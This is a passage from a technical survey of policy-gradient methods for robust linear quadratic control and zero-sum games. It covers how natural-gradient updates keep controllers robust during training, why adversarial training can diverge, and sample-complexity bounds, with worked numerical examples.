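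The two versions differ in the matrix that the natural gradient removes. In mixed design, it is Δ_K, which is hard to estimate from trial runs. In the game, it is Σ_{K,L}, which an engineer who can inject disturbances into the system or a simulator can estimate by recording states while the opponent plays. This makes sample-based versions possible, although noisy estimates require an extra safety margin.

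If the game's random starting states cover every direction, Σ_{K,L} has full rank, so the ordinary gradient no longer stops at a gain just because disturbances never reach part of the state. But in the one-dimensional example, Σ_{K,L(K)} still grows without limit near the left edge, so an update with a fixed step size can still overshoot the robust set.

### Solving the inner loop

The opponent's problem resembles LQR with the signs reversed, which makes stability harder to guarantee. In LQR, an unstable system has infinite cost. In the game, the penalty on the opponent's disturbance can cancel the other costs while the state diverges. In the one-dimensional system with γ = 3, suppose that K = 0.1 and w = 0.335x. The state grows by 23.5% at every step, but the opponent's penalty is 9 × 0.335² ≈ 1.01 per unit of x², which cancels the state and control costs of 1 + 0.1² and keeps the total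 at zero. Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi identified this problem in the general case and concluded that the cost no longer indicates whether the system is stable.

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) proved that when the controller is robust, the inner loop's natural gradient steps in L still keep the system stable and converge to L(K) at a linear rate, provided the step size is at most 1/(2‖γ²I − DᵀP_{K,L}D‖). The opponent can start at L = 0. The proof adapts an argument by contradiction from Bu and colleagues, because the coercivity argument for LQR does not apply.

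For K = 0.40 and γ = 3, three steps of the longest permitted length move L from 0 to −0.151, then −0.193, then −0.197. The total per unit of squared starting state is 1.81 without an opponent, 2.19 after one step and 2.22 after two. In this example, a few steps bring the opponent close to the exact reply.

### Reversing the loops

*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gave the first convergence proof for policy gradient methods in these games. It used the opposite order, with the opponent in the outer loop and the controller finding its best reply in the inner loop. Zhang, Yang and Başar did not yet know a condition on K or a step size that would keep the system stable with the controller in the outer loop. The mixed design paper supplied one a few months later.

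When the opponent's gain L is fixed, choosing the controller's gain K is an LQR problem with A − DL in place of A and Q − γ²LᵀL in place of Q. If Q − γ²LᵀL is positive definite, the LQR theory applies and the cost is coercive in K, so the inner loop keeps the system stable and converges at a linear rate.

To keep the state cost positive definite, Zhang, Yang and Başar project L back onto the set

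Ω = {L : Q − γ²LᵀL ⪰ ζI},

where ζ is a small positive number. Unlike the robust set, Ω is convex and restricts the entries of L directly, so the projection is feasible. After each projection the controller can find a stabilizing reply, regardless of the outer step size. With a suitable step size, the method converges at a rate of order 1/t after t outer steps, and at a linear rate near the equilibrium. In simulations, it often converged even without the projection.

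The approach applies only to games whose equilibrium lies in Ω, which means that the penalty on the opponent's action at equilibrium must be smaller than the state cost in every direction. Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi objected that this assumption is not standard and that the method requires knowing a suitable ζ in advance.

The reversed order also does not keep the controller robust during training. In the one-dimensional system with γ = 1.6, the equilibrium is K ≈ 0.875 and L ≈ −0.342, which satisfies the assumption. If the opponent starts at L = 0, the first inner loop returns the LQR optimum, K ≈ 0.618. Its norm is 1.90, well above the bound. The controllers improve as the opponent becomes stronger, but they enter the robust set only at L ≈ −0.234, about two thirds of the way to the equilibrium. Every intermediate pair is stable and the final controller is robust, but controllers computed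 before that point would have no guarantee on a real machine with that level of model error.

Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi removed the projection and allowed either player to take the outer loop. That player, the leader, uses natural gradient or quasi-Newton steps, and the follower may use any first-order method, including the ordinary gradient. From a suitable starting point, natural gradient converges sublinearly at first and linearly later. Quasi-Newton steps converge quadratically. The analysis also allows larger steps than the projected method.

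The analysis shows that policy gradient methods still solve LQR when the state cost has negative eigenvalues, which can occur in the follower's problem. Its central requirement is that the two gains together stabilize the system. If the opponent leads from L = 0, the first controller is again the LQR optimum, so removing the projection does not by itself protect robustness. If the controller leads with natural gradient steps from a robust gain, the method is the double loop and the one-step theorem applies.

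### Why adversarial training can become unstable

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning applies the same idea to controllers trained in simulation. A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017 to train the controller together with an adversary that disturbs it. The adversary improves for a number of steps while the controller stays fixed, then the controller improves while the adversary stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. The approach worked well in experiments but had no guarantee of stability.

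Zhang, Hu and Başar examined the scheme in the linear quadratic game, where the equilibrium is known. Their main example has one state, with A = 2.7, B = −0.45, D = −0.15, Q = R = 1 and γ² = 2.0736. The table describes three controller gains, with the norm scaled so that the robustness bound is 1, as in their paper.

| Gain K | Factor A − BK | Scaled norm | Opponent's best reply L(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
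| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | none |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | −2.56 |
| −5.50 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The robust set runs from about K = −6.66 to K = −4.95. The stabilizing set is wider, from −8.22 to −3.78.

In the first failure, training starts from K = −4.6 and L = 0. The state shrinks by more than a third at every step, but the norm is above the bound, so the opponent has no best reply. By choosing L ≈ 2.47, the opponent can hold the state constant. Per unit of squared state, each step then adds 22.2 in state and control costs, while the penalty on the disturbance subtracts only 12.6. When Zhang and colleagues improved L with K fixed, L moved straight toward the unstable region, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. A smaller step size only delays the failure, because the problem of choosing L for this K has no finite solution.

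The second failure starts from the robust controller K = −6.6. The opponent took natural gradient steps with η = 0.005 and reached its best reply, L ≈ −2.56, within the 100 steps allowed. Zhang and colleagues then held this L fixed and trained the controller against it. After enough training, the controller moved into the unstable region, again even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

This happens because the penalty on the opponent's disturbance is subtracted from the total that the controller minimizes. At L = −2.56, that penalty is 13.6 per unit of squared state, while the penalty on the state itself is only 1. A controller that takes this opponent as fixed can therefore lower its total by keeping the state large. At K ≈ −2.92, the two gains together hold the state constant. Control effort then adds 8.6, so the net total falls by 4.0 at every step. Before reaching −2.92, K leaves the robust set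 at −4.95 and stops stabilizing the undisturbed system at −3.78.

The first controller step after the opponent finds its best reply is safe and is the same as in the double loop. The later steps cause the failure because they still use that reply, which was computed for the earlier controller. If the opponent recalculates its reply after the first step, the incentive to keep the state large does not build up in this way. From K = −6.6, the double loop with η = 0.005 moves to K ≈ −6.37, and η could be as large as 0.018. Full Gauss-Newton steps go to −5.78, −5.52 and −5.50.

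This system also violates the assumption behind the 2019 projection. At the equilibrium, the cost of the opponent's input is about 1.62 per unit of squared state, which exceeds the state cost of 1, so Ω does not contain the equilibrium for any positive ζ. The double loop does not need that assumption.

### The start and the update that work

Zhang and colleagues proved that the double loop works from every robust starting gain, under standard assumptions from robust control that ensure an equilibrium exists. The outer-loop proof comes from mixed design. Every controller in the sequence stays robust, so the opponent always has a best reply, and K converges to the equilibrium at a rate of order 1/N. The guarantee depends on both the update and a robust starting gain, and the two failures show what can happen when either is missing.

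As in mixed design, an engineer who has only a stabilizing controller can first lower its H-infinity norm until the controller is robust. Zhang and colleagues proposed using finite differences of the norm when no formula for its slope is available, assuming the engineer can evaluate the norm from a model or estimate it from data. In the example, they started from K = −4.6 with a step size of 0.007, and the norm took roughly 55 steps to fall from 1.33 to the bound of 1. Training against the opponent then converged quickly from the new gain, even though each player took only one step per turn.

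They tested the method in simulations but left its theoretical guarantee open. The later theorem on direct H-infinity policy search fills part of this gap.

### Updating both players at once

Solving an inner loop after every controller step takes a lot of computation. In a simpler method, both players take one step per round, either in turn or simultaneously. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that these updates usually converged from a robust start, even when both players used the same step size, but sometimes failed from other starts. Some runs that began from a robust start still failed to converge or lost robustness when the opponent took several steps per turn without fully solving its problem. Zhang and colleagues could not identify exactly which starts are safe for these methods.

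The one-dimensional system shows that such a method can converge without keeping the controller robust. In an example with γ = 1.6, the controller starts at K = 0.85, where the norm is 1.54. With η = 0.05, below the limit of about 0.062, the double loop moves the controller to K ≈ 0.872, toward the equilibrium and further inside the robust set.

Both players now take natural gradient steps simultaneously, with the same η and the opponent starting at L = 0. There is no disturbance at first, so the controller takes an ordinary LQR step toward 0.618. That step ends at K ≈ 0.791, where the norm is 1.61, already above the bound. K falls further, to about 0.721 with a norm of 1.71, while the opponent is still adjusting. K returns to the robust set on the tenth step and then settles at the equilibrium. Letting the opponent move first helps only slightly, since the controller's first step still ends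 just outside the set, at K ≈ 0.796.

An engineer who only needs the final controller might accept this temporary loss of robustness. But when a controller learns while running a machine, it needs to stay robust throughout learning, which implicit regularization is meant to ensure and the simultaneous method does not. Starting the opponent at its best reply would make the first controller step safe, but that reply would be out of date by the next step, so the one-step theorem would no longer apply.

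### Other games

Convergence results for other games do not establish that a controller stays robust during training. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) studies games in which the players' objectives can depend in a more general way on how often states and actions occur. Its single-loop method alternates gradient steps between the players and projects each result back onto the set of permitted policies. With suitable step sizes, enough samples and a small explicit regularization term, it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. Under stronger assumptions, the final policies, and not just the best ones found along the way, converge in expectation.

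These results guarantee convergence, but not that every policy along the way satisfies an H-infinity bound. The projection explicitly keeps policies within the permitted set. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* also points to an obstacle to using such proofs in control. Earlier results for games with finitely many states and actions rely on a globally smooth cost, while linear quadratic games have unbounded states and costs that are not globally smooth.

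Zhang and colleagues cite 2019 work by Mazumdar, Ratliff and others showing that policy gradient methods can fail to converge in general-sum linear quadratic games, where one player's loss need not equal the other's gain. The mixed design argument does not apply to these games, because the opponent's best reply no longer gives the worst case for the controller. A single cost matrix P_K therefore cannot represent both the controller's cost and its robustness.

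Adversarial training usually involves nonlinear systems and neural network policies. The linear theory covers part of this setting, since w may be a nonlinear function of the state and can represent the error from approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one. A robust linear controller tolerates that error if the error's gain stays below 1/γ. But Zhang and colleagues left training a nonlinear controller against a nonlinear adversary for future work. Their proof requires the quadratic certificate xᵀP_Kx to remain valid after each update, and a nonlinear system may have no quadratic certificate.

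## Learning from samples: keeping a margin when gradients are noisy

Without a model, the engineer has to estimate the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton steps from trial runs, and errors in the estimates can take the controller out of the robust set. To address this, some researchers have proved that the controller keeps a fixed distance from the edge of the set, and others have proved that the training method corrects small errors instead of accumulating them.

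### Why the exact proof leaves too little room

The proof for exact steps certifies the next gain by adding a small multiple α of a second matrix to the cost matrix P_K. How small α must be depends on the current gain, and the proof does not rule out that α, and the margin with it, shrinks toward zero over successive steps. This is harmless when steps are exact, because any positive margin is enough. But an engineer who estimates every step from the same number of trial runs makes errors of roughly the same size each time. If the margin can become arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trial runs is sure to be enough.

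In the one-dimensional system with γ = 3, the gain K = 0.354 lies 0.00045 inside the left edge of the robust set. A natural gradient step with η = 10⁻⁴ moves it inward by about 0.0005, so it ends about 0.001 from the edge. An error of 0.002 toward the edge would take it outside the set. At this step size, that corresponds to an error of 20 in the estimated direction, which is normal for an estimate based on a single run.

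### Estimating a slope from costs alone

A zeroth-order gradient estimate uses only observed costs. The engineer changes the gain by a small random amount, runs the system and records the cost. If the gain has d adjustable entries, U is a random matrix of length 1 and r is the size of the change, one run gives the sample

(d/r) · cost(K + rU) · U.

The average of many such samples approximates the slope, because changes that raise the cost receive slightly more weight than changes that lower it.

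For example, the LQR cost of the one-dimensional system at K = 1 is 2.00 and its slope is 2. With r = 0.1, the engineer observes a cost of 2.23 at K = 1.1 or 1.83 at K = 0.9, which gives a gradient sample of +22.3 or −18.3. The average of the two samples, 2.02, is close to the true slope, but each one is off by about 20. Reducing r to 0.01 removes nearly all of the 0.02 bias, but the individual samples grow to about ±200.

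A two-point estimate compares the costs at K + rU and K − rU. Here, a single pair gives (2.23 − 1.83)/0.2 ≈ 2.02. On a noisy system, the comparison is this accurate only if both runs receive the same random noise, which an engineer can arrange in a simulator but usually not on a real machine.

The risk-sensitive cost, the logarithm of an average exponential, is even harder to estimate from samples. If x is Gaussian with variance s², the variance of exp(βx²/2) becomes infinite once βs² reaches 1/2, half the value at which its mean becomes infinite. Averages over trial runs therefore become erratic well before the cost becomes infinite, because a few runs with very high cost dominate them.

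*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* describes another obstacle, which is that the logarithm of a noisy average is a biased estimate. No fixed number of runs controls the bias for all gains, because the logarithm becomes arbitrarily steep near zero. Leaving out the logarithm doesn't help, since the exponential also has unbounded slope. The natural gradient also requires Δ_K, which the engineer cannot sample directly.

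The paper therefore works with the equivalent zero-sum game, in which the cost is a plain sum and an opponent produces the disturbance. For the robust control problem, the engineer needs a simulator that accepts chosen disturbances and returns the resulting cost, but doesn't need to know the matrices inside it. For the risk-sensitive problem, building the simulator also requires the covariance of the natural noise. In the paper's example of a wind turbine, engineers can estimate this covariance from past wind records without modelling the turbine.

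### A simpler robust set for tasks of fixed length

The 2021 theorem covers tasks that end after N steps. The controller has a separate gain for each step, and the system may change over time. The Riccati equation starts from a fixed final cost and gives each step's cost matrix from that of the next step. A list of gains is robust if γ²I − DᵀPD is positive definite at every step where a disturbance can act. Here P is the cost matrix of the state the disturbance reaches. There is no stability condition, because the state cannot diverge in finitely many steps.

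A two-step version of the one-dimensional system shows what this set looks like. Let a be the gain at the first step and b the gain at the second, with γ = 3 and a final cost of x². The cost matrix between the two steps is

p = 1 + b² + (9/8)(1 − b)²,

and the gains are robust when p is below 9. This allows every b between −1.346 and 2.404, and any a at all. The gain b = 2.2 would destabilize the system if the controller used it forever, but here it acts only once.

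The cost is still not coercive. From the start of the task, the worst-case cost per unit of squared state is

1 + a² + (1 − a)² · 9p/(9 − p).

As b approaches 2.404, p approaches 9 and this expression goes to infinity for every a except a = 1, where it stays at 2. At a = 1 the controller cancels the state in the first step, so the later cost of that state does not matter. A falling cost therefore does not guarantee that the gains stay robust, and the argument must again use the cost matrices.

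### The smaller set and its margin

Let ζ be the slack of the starting gains, meaning the smallest eigenvalue of γ²I − DᵀPD over all steps. The proof replaces the robust set with a smaller set, which contains the gains that satisfy

P_K ⪯ P_start + (ζ / (2‖D‖²)) · I

at every step, where P_start is the cost matrix of the starting gains. The cost matrix may thus rise above its starting value, but only by a fixed amount. A rise of that size increases DᵀPD by at most ζ/2, so at least half of the original slack remains. Wu (2023), in *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, writes out this calculation.

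Suppose training in the two-step example starts at a = 1 and b = 2.2. Then p is 7.46 and the slack is 1.54. In the smaller set, p can rise to at most 8.23, which keeps b between −1.246 and 2.305, about 0.1 inside each edge of the robust set. The cost from the start of the task can rise from 2 to at most 2.77, so the magnitude of a is at most 1.33. The smaller set is therefore bounded, unlike the robust set.

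This set is compact and lies strictly inside the robust set, so quantities that can grow without limit near the robust set's edge, such as the slope and curvature of the cost, have finite maxima on it. These maxima make it possible to choose a single step size, perturbation size and number of samples for the whole run, which the exact proof did not allow.

The training method estimates both loops of the game from samples:

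1. For the current controller, the inner loop perturbs the opponent's gain at random, estimates the slope and takes gradient or natural gradient steps until the reply is nearly optimal.
2. The outer loop perturbs the controller at random and runs the inner loop again for each perturbed controller.
3. The resulting costs give an estimate of the controller's slope. Separate runs with the unperturbed gains give an estimate of Σ_{K,L}, the matrix that the natural gradient removes.
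4. The controller takes one natural gradient step, and the cycle starts again.

Estimating Σ_{K,L} from separate runs doubles the number of runs but avoids the bias that the perturbations would cause. The perturbed controllers must also be robust, because otherwise the opponent has no best reply.

An exact natural gradient step never raises the cost matrix, but an estimated step may raise it a little, and these rises can add up. Wu's version of the proof bounds the rise in one step by a multiple of three errors: the bias from perturbing the gain, the remaining error in the opponent's reply, and the random error in the estimated slope. If each step of a T-step run raises the matrix by at most 1/T of the permitted total, the gains stay in the smaller set. Longer runs therefore need more accurate estimates at each step.

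Implicit regularization now holds with high probability. For any chosen failure probability δ, enough samples ensure that every gain in the run stays in the smaller set with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making failure a hundred times less likely takes fairly few extra samples. There is still a small chance that random errors take the controller out of the set, which cannot happen with exact steps of suitable size.

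### How many samples it takes

The theorem measures accuracy by ε, the average squared size of E_K over the outer steps. Its bound on the number of samples for the outer loop is of order ε⁻⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 32. The corresponding bound for LQR is of order ε⁻², where ε measures the excess cost. In LQR, any sufficiently small step that lowers the cost keeps the controller stable, whereas the game requires an estimate accurate enough to control the whole cost matrix.

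The ε⁻⁵ bound omits the runs that the inner loop needs to find the opponent's replies. With those runs included, Wu calculated a total of ε⁻⁹ from the intermediate results. The method takes about 1/ε outer steps, perturbs the controller about 1/ε⁴ times in each, and uses about 1/ε⁴ runs to find each reply.

Wu reduced the total to ε⁻³. The largest reduction comes from computing the opponent's reply once per outer step and using it for all the perturbed controllers. This works because at the best reply a small change in the opponent's gain has no first-order effect on the cost. Wu also showed that less accurate replies and larger perturbations are enough. Two-point estimates lower the total to ε⁻², but this assumes the same noise in both runs, which Wu notes is limiting.

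In a journal article with the same title as the thesis, Wu, Barakat and colleagues (2025) obtained ε⁻² with single-point estimates too, so achieving this bound no longer requires repeating the noise. The table compares the totals.

| Result | Cost observations per perturbation | Order of total samples | Growth when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, as counted by Wu | one | ε⁻⁹ | 512 times |
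| Wu | one | ε⁻³ | 8 times |
| Wu | two, with the same noise | ε⁻² | 4 times |
| Wu and colleagues | one | ε⁻² | 4 times |

These are upper bounds, and they omit constants that depend on the system and the starting margin, so a better exponent does not show that learning is practical for a particular machine. With a thin margin, for example, the cost is nearly flat in some direction of the opponent's gain, so a reply with almost the right cost can still be far from the best reply.

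The 2021 theorem also bounds only an average over the run, while an engineer normally wants to use the final controller. Wu and colleagues proved that the last gain converges, at a linear rate when the gradients are exact. Their proof combines implicit regularization with gradient dominance, which Wu proves in the thesis for the whole smaller set, not just near the optimum.

### What the simulations tested

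The simulations in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* use a five-step task with three states, three controls and three disturbance inputs. The penalty on the disturbance is 5, so the slack ζ must be between 0 and 5.

With exact gradients, the double loop converged from starts with slacks of 0.50 and 0.020. The slack never decreased in either run under the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates, as the theory predicts. The outer natural gradient step size was 3 × 10⁻⁶ from the first start and about a twelfth of that from the second, which is closer to the edge.

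The experiments with estimated gradients were easier. When the researchers sampled the inner loop, they used a million perturbed gains per gradient estimate, started with a slack of 1.87 and took exact outer steps. When they sampled the outer loop, they used half a million perturbed controllers per step, started with a slack of 3.23 and calculated the opponent's replies from the model. The controllers stayed robust and the runs converged.

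No experiment sampled both loops at once, although the theorem covers that case. At these batch sizes, a single outer step would take at least 5 × 10¹¹ runs, even if each inner loop needed only one update. The simulations also did not combine noisy gradients with a start very close to the edge, where the uniform margin matters most. The experiments support the two parts of the method separately but do not show that the complete method is practical.

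The researchers also tried shortcuts in which the opponent does not find its best reply before each controller step. From another pair of starting gains, alternating single steps diverged with a step size of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. They still diverged when the opponent took steps a thousand times longer than the controller's, or took ten steps per turn.

### Why the margin does not carry over to infinite time

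When a task has no end, a bound on the cost matrix no longer keeps the gains away from the edge of the robust set. In the one-dimensional system with γ = 3, the same construction would allow P_K to rise to 4.5 plus half its starting value, a total of at least 5.33. But P_K never exceeds 5.21 in the robust set, so the set defined by this bound would be the entire robust set and provide no margin.

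The construction protects only the disturbance condition. At the left edge in this example, that condition still holds with a slack of 5.82, but M_K is no longer stable. A fixed-length task does not require a stable M_K. The 2021 paper left open whether implicit regularization holds for sampled gradients in the infinite-horizon problem, and also listed controllers without full state measurement as future work.

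### When the training method tolerates errors

A robust controller keeps the machine stable despite errors in the model, while a robust training method still finds a good controller despite errors in its updates. These properties are independent. For example, a training method for LQR may reliably approach the LQR optimum despite large errors in its updates, but the optimal controller can still violate the robustness bound.

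Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied the second property for LQR. They analyzed policy iteration, which is the same as taking full Gauss-Newton steps. They treated training as a dynamical system whose state is the cost matrix P_i after i updates and whose input is the error in each update. This let them use input-to-state stability, a concept that control engineers normally apply to machines.

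Let P* be the optimal cost matrix and e the largest error in any update. Small-disturbance input-to-state stability means that, as long as e is below some threshold,

‖P_i − P*‖ ≤ κ(‖P₁ − P*‖, i) + ξ(e).

The function κ increases with the initial distance from the optimum and decays to zero as i grows. The function ξ is continuous, increases with the error and is zero when the error is zero. The effect of a poor start therefore disappears over time, and what remains depends on the size of the largest error, not on the number of errors.

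Close to the optimum, Pang and Jiang derived this from a simple inequality:

next distance ≤ σ · current distance + c · e, with σ < 1.

Each later step shrinks the effect of an old error by the factor σ, so the total effect of all the errors is at most ce(1 + σ + σ² + …) = ce/(1 − σ). If σ is one half, a thousand errors have at most twice the effect that the bound allows for one. Pang and Jiang extended the guarantee to every stabilizing start. They showed that if the errors are small enough, a finite number of updates brings the cost matrix close to the optimum and keeps every gain along the way stabilizing. If the errors go to zero, the method converges to the optimum.

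Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, combined the two kinds of robustness. They studied the infinite-horizon risk-sensitive problem, where the gains must satisfy an H-infinity bound, and used full Gauss-Newton steps for both the controller and the opponent. They proved small-disturbance input-to-state stability for each loop. In the outer loop, if the disturbance stays below a threshold that depends on how far the starting cost is above the optimum, the gains remain in the robust set and the cost matrix settles near P*.

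The one-dimensional system with γ = 3 shows why full steps can tolerate errors. From any robust starting gain, an exact full step leads to a gain between 0.673 and 0.925. The nearer edge of the robust set is 0.319 away from this range, so an error smaller than that cannot push the next gain out of the set. If every update from K = 0.40 puts the gain 0.1 too low, the next three gains are 0.647, 0.573 and 0.579, and the gain settles at about 0.578, where the norm is 2.00, well below the bound.

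Errors of a fixed size accumulate more when steps are shorter, because each update corrects a smaller part of the previous errors. With steps a tenth as long, the same error of 0.1 moves the gain from the optimum to outside the robust set in four updates. But if the error comes from estimating the gradient, a shorter step reduces its effect on the gain.

Cui and colleagues also proved that the same finite number of inner updates reaches a given accuracy for all controllers whose cost is below a chosen level. Otherwise, the number of inner updates might grow as the controller changes, until the double loop becomes too slow to use. In the one-dimensional system, even at K = 0.354, the first four evaluations of the opponent's gain give costs of 1.93, 2.61, 2.90 and 3.02, approaching the final value of 3.06.

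They also proved that the exact outer loop converges at a linear rate from every robust start, assuming the cost penalizes every direction of the state. The 2019 analysis of mixed design had guaranteed this rate only near the optimum. However, the theorem on errors establishes only that a safe threshold exists. To rely on it, an engineer still has to determine the threshold and how much data keeps the errors below it.

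### Learning from recorded data

Cui and colleagues also developed a version that needs no model and collects all its data before training begins. An exploratory controller and an exploratory opponent run the system with added random inputs while the engineer records the states, controls and disturbances. The method then uses the same data for every update, estimating the quantities the updates need by least squares.

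The machine never runs the intermediate controllers, so one that lost robustness would not directly endanger it. The calculation still requires them to be robust, because otherwise the Riccati equation may have no usable solution. The exploratory controller has to keep the system well behaved while the opponent injects disturbances, and the recorded inputs have to vary enough to reveal the effect of each one. The estimates converge to the correct values as the recording gets longer, but this result assumes unlimited data and does not establish how long a recording is needed.

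The method also needs a robust gain to start from. Cui and colleagues propose estimating A, B and D from the same recording and using those estimates to find this gain. The engineer then has an approximate model and could also calculate the final controller directly from it.

*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos, 2026) applies this model-based approach while the system is running. The method estimates the unknown system by least squares and constructs a set around the estimate that contains the true system with high probability. It then selects a model for which the game's Riccati equation has a suitable solution, and computes the players' strategies from that model. This choice of model keeps the calculation well defined, as the update rule does in the double loop. However, a controller that meets a bound on the selected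 model may exceed it on the true system, so an engineer who needs the bound has to reserve some of the margin for the remaining model error.

Researchers have also applied zeroth-order methods to problems without a worst-case bound. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) considers systems with multiplicative noise, which grows with the state or the control. The controller randomizes its commands, and an entropy term in the cost rewards this randomness. The sampled version of the method estimates the gradient from runs of limited length, without access to the system's parameters. The objective is an average cost, so a low value does not guarantee that the controller meets an H-infinity bound.

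## How it differs from explicit regularization

The natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates keep a controller robust without a check for robustness or a separate step that enforces the bound γ. The engineer still chooses γ, which appears in the cost and in every update. Explicit regularization adds an enforcement step or changes the objective. The alternatives differ in whether the controller is robust throughout training, where training ends and how much computation it takes.

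### How γ enters the update

γ acts through P̃_K, the matrix that values the next state under the worst disturbance. In the one-dimensional system, P̃_K = P_K/(1 − P_K/γ²), so a smaller γ makes future states more expensive. With γ = 1.6 and K = 0.9, P_K is 1.88 and P̃_K is 7.09, and a full Gauss-Newton step leads to K ≈ 0.876. Without a bound, the LQR value of 1.83 takes the place of P̃_K. The same step then leads to K ≈ 0.646, where the norm is 1.84.

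The robust set for γ = 1.6 extends from K ≈ 0.801 to K ≈ 1.080. The table compares two runs that start at K = 0.9 with step size η = 0.05, one using gradient descent on the LQR cost and the other using the natural gradient of mixed design.

| Step | LQR: gain K | LQR: norm | Mixed design: gain K | Mixed design: norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.49 | 0.900 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.828 | 1.57 | 0.881 | 1.51 |
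| 2 | 0.773 | 1.63 | 0.876 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 1.69 | 0.875 | 1.52 |
| Limit | 0.618 | 1.90 | 0.875 | 1.52 |

The LQR run leaves the robust set on its second step, by which time the average cost has fallen from 1.83 to 1.68. The natural gradient does no better on the LQR cost, moving to 0.828 and then 0.775 with the same step size. Rescaling the gradient therefore does not enforce a bound that is missing from the cost. The guarantee requires both the rescaled gradient and a cost that includes γ, because the ordinary gradient of mixed design can still overshoot the robust set.

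It also covers only the bound that the engineer entered. With γ = 3, training from K = 0.9 ends at K ≈ 0.673, where the norm is 1.79, which satisfies a bound of 3 but not one of 1.6. Although the robustness requirement is enforced implicitly, the engineer has to state it explicitly by choosing the bound, where disturbances enter (through D), and which signals count as output (through C and E). The engineer also has to supply a robust starting gain.

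### Projection, penalties and barriers

The next table shows where different methods end up on the same system when the engineer wants a norm below 1.6. The last column shows whether the method guarantees that bound throughout training, given exact calculations and suitable steps.

| Method | Engineer's setting | Final K | Average cost | Norm | Bound guaranteed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
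| LQR alone | none | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.90 | no |
| Projection | γ = 1.6 | 0.801 | 1.71 | 1.60 | yes |
| Penalty on squared norm | weight 0.1 | 0.717 | 1.65 | 1.72 | no |
| Penalty on squared norm | weight 0.3 | 0.824 | 1.73 | 1.57 | no |
| Adjustable penalty weight | γ = 1.6 | 0.801 | 1.71 | 1.60 | no |
| Logarithmic barrier | γ = 1.6, weight 0.1 | 0.869 | 1.79 | 1.52 | yes |
| Multiplicative noise | variance 0.6 | 0.820 | 1.73 | 1.58 | no |
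| Mixed design, natural gradient | γ = 1.6 | 0.875 | 1.79 | 1.52 | yes |

Projection corrects the LQR step after it is taken. From K = 0.9, the second step would end at 0.773, and the projection moves the gain back to 0.801. Training stops there because every further step points out of the set. This gain gives the lowest average cost that the bound allows, but the norm is exactly at the bound of 1.6, so an engineer who needs a strict inequality has to project onto a slightly smaller set.

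Mixed design ends further inside the set, at a norm of 1.52, because it minimizes an upper bound on the average cost. Its average cost is 10.9% above the LQR optimum, compared with 5.6% for projection. A designer who wants the lowest average cost at the norm bound may not want to accept the additional 5.3 percentage points.

When a system has several states, projecting onto the robust set can be too hard to compute. Projection works well for simpler sets, as in Zhang, Yang and Başar's method for zero-sum games. Zhang and colleagues classify that method's projection step as explicit regularization.

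A penalty avoids the search for a nearest point. In the table, the penalty is a weight times the squared norm, added to the LQR cost. A weight of 0.1 is too small, and 0.3 is large enough. The threshold, about 0.246, depends on the system, so the engineer has to find it by trial or calculation. If the penalty is instead the squared excess over γ, which penalizes only violations, the optimum lies slightly outside the set for every finite weight, because the penalty's slope is zero at the edge while the LQR cost still decreases outward.

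One can also adjust the weight during training, raising it when the controller violates the bound and lowering it otherwise, but never below zero. In the example, the weight settles at 0.246 and the gain settles at the edge of the robust set. But a weight that starts at zero stays at zero as long as the controller is robust. Starting from K = 0.9, the first two steps are therefore the same as the LQR steps, and the controller has to leave the robust set before the weight rises.

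A logarithmic barrier goes to infinity at the edge of the robust set. The version in the table adds −0.1 ln(γ² − ‖T(K)‖²) to the LQR cost, where ‖T(K)‖ is the H-infinity norm. The sum is coercive over the robust set, so the level-set argument applies again and any descent method with suitable steps keeps ‖T(K)‖ below γ. The barrier moves the optimum inward by an amount that depends on its weight. With a weight of 0.01, the optimum is at K ≈ 0.810.

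The mixed design cost also contains a logarithm, but it is not a barrier, because the cost can stay finite at the edge. A barrier gives a guarantee for any choice of update, but using one requires computing the norm and its slope at every step. The barrier's slope grows without limit near the edge, so plain gradient descent needs shorter steps the closer it starts to the edge, whereas the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates in mixed design do not.

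### Constraints on averages

Reinforcement learning has its own methods for constrained problems, usually called constrained policy optimization or safe reinforcement learning. Besides the main objective, the designer sets a limit on the expected total of some quantity, such as energy use or time spent in a dangerous area. Zhang and colleagues point out that, of the policy optimization methods they reviewed, only those of Achiam and colleagues (2017) and Chow and colleagues (2018) guarantee that the constraint holds during learning.

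Such a limit is easier to estimate from trial runs than an H-infinity norm because it is an average of observed costs, but for the same reason it does not control the worst case. In the one-dimensional system, limiting the average squared state to 1.04 allows every gain between about 0.80 and 1.20. The norm is close to 1.6 for gains near 0.80, but 1.94 at the upper end. Both ends keep the state equally small on average, but the larger gain responds much more strongly to a disturbance that alternates in sign, and its control effort adds to the output.

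### Training with multiplicative noise

Making the training system less predictable can also make a controller robust. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, studied LQR problems in which the matrices A and B change randomly at every step. This multiplicative noise acts like a model error that changes at each step.

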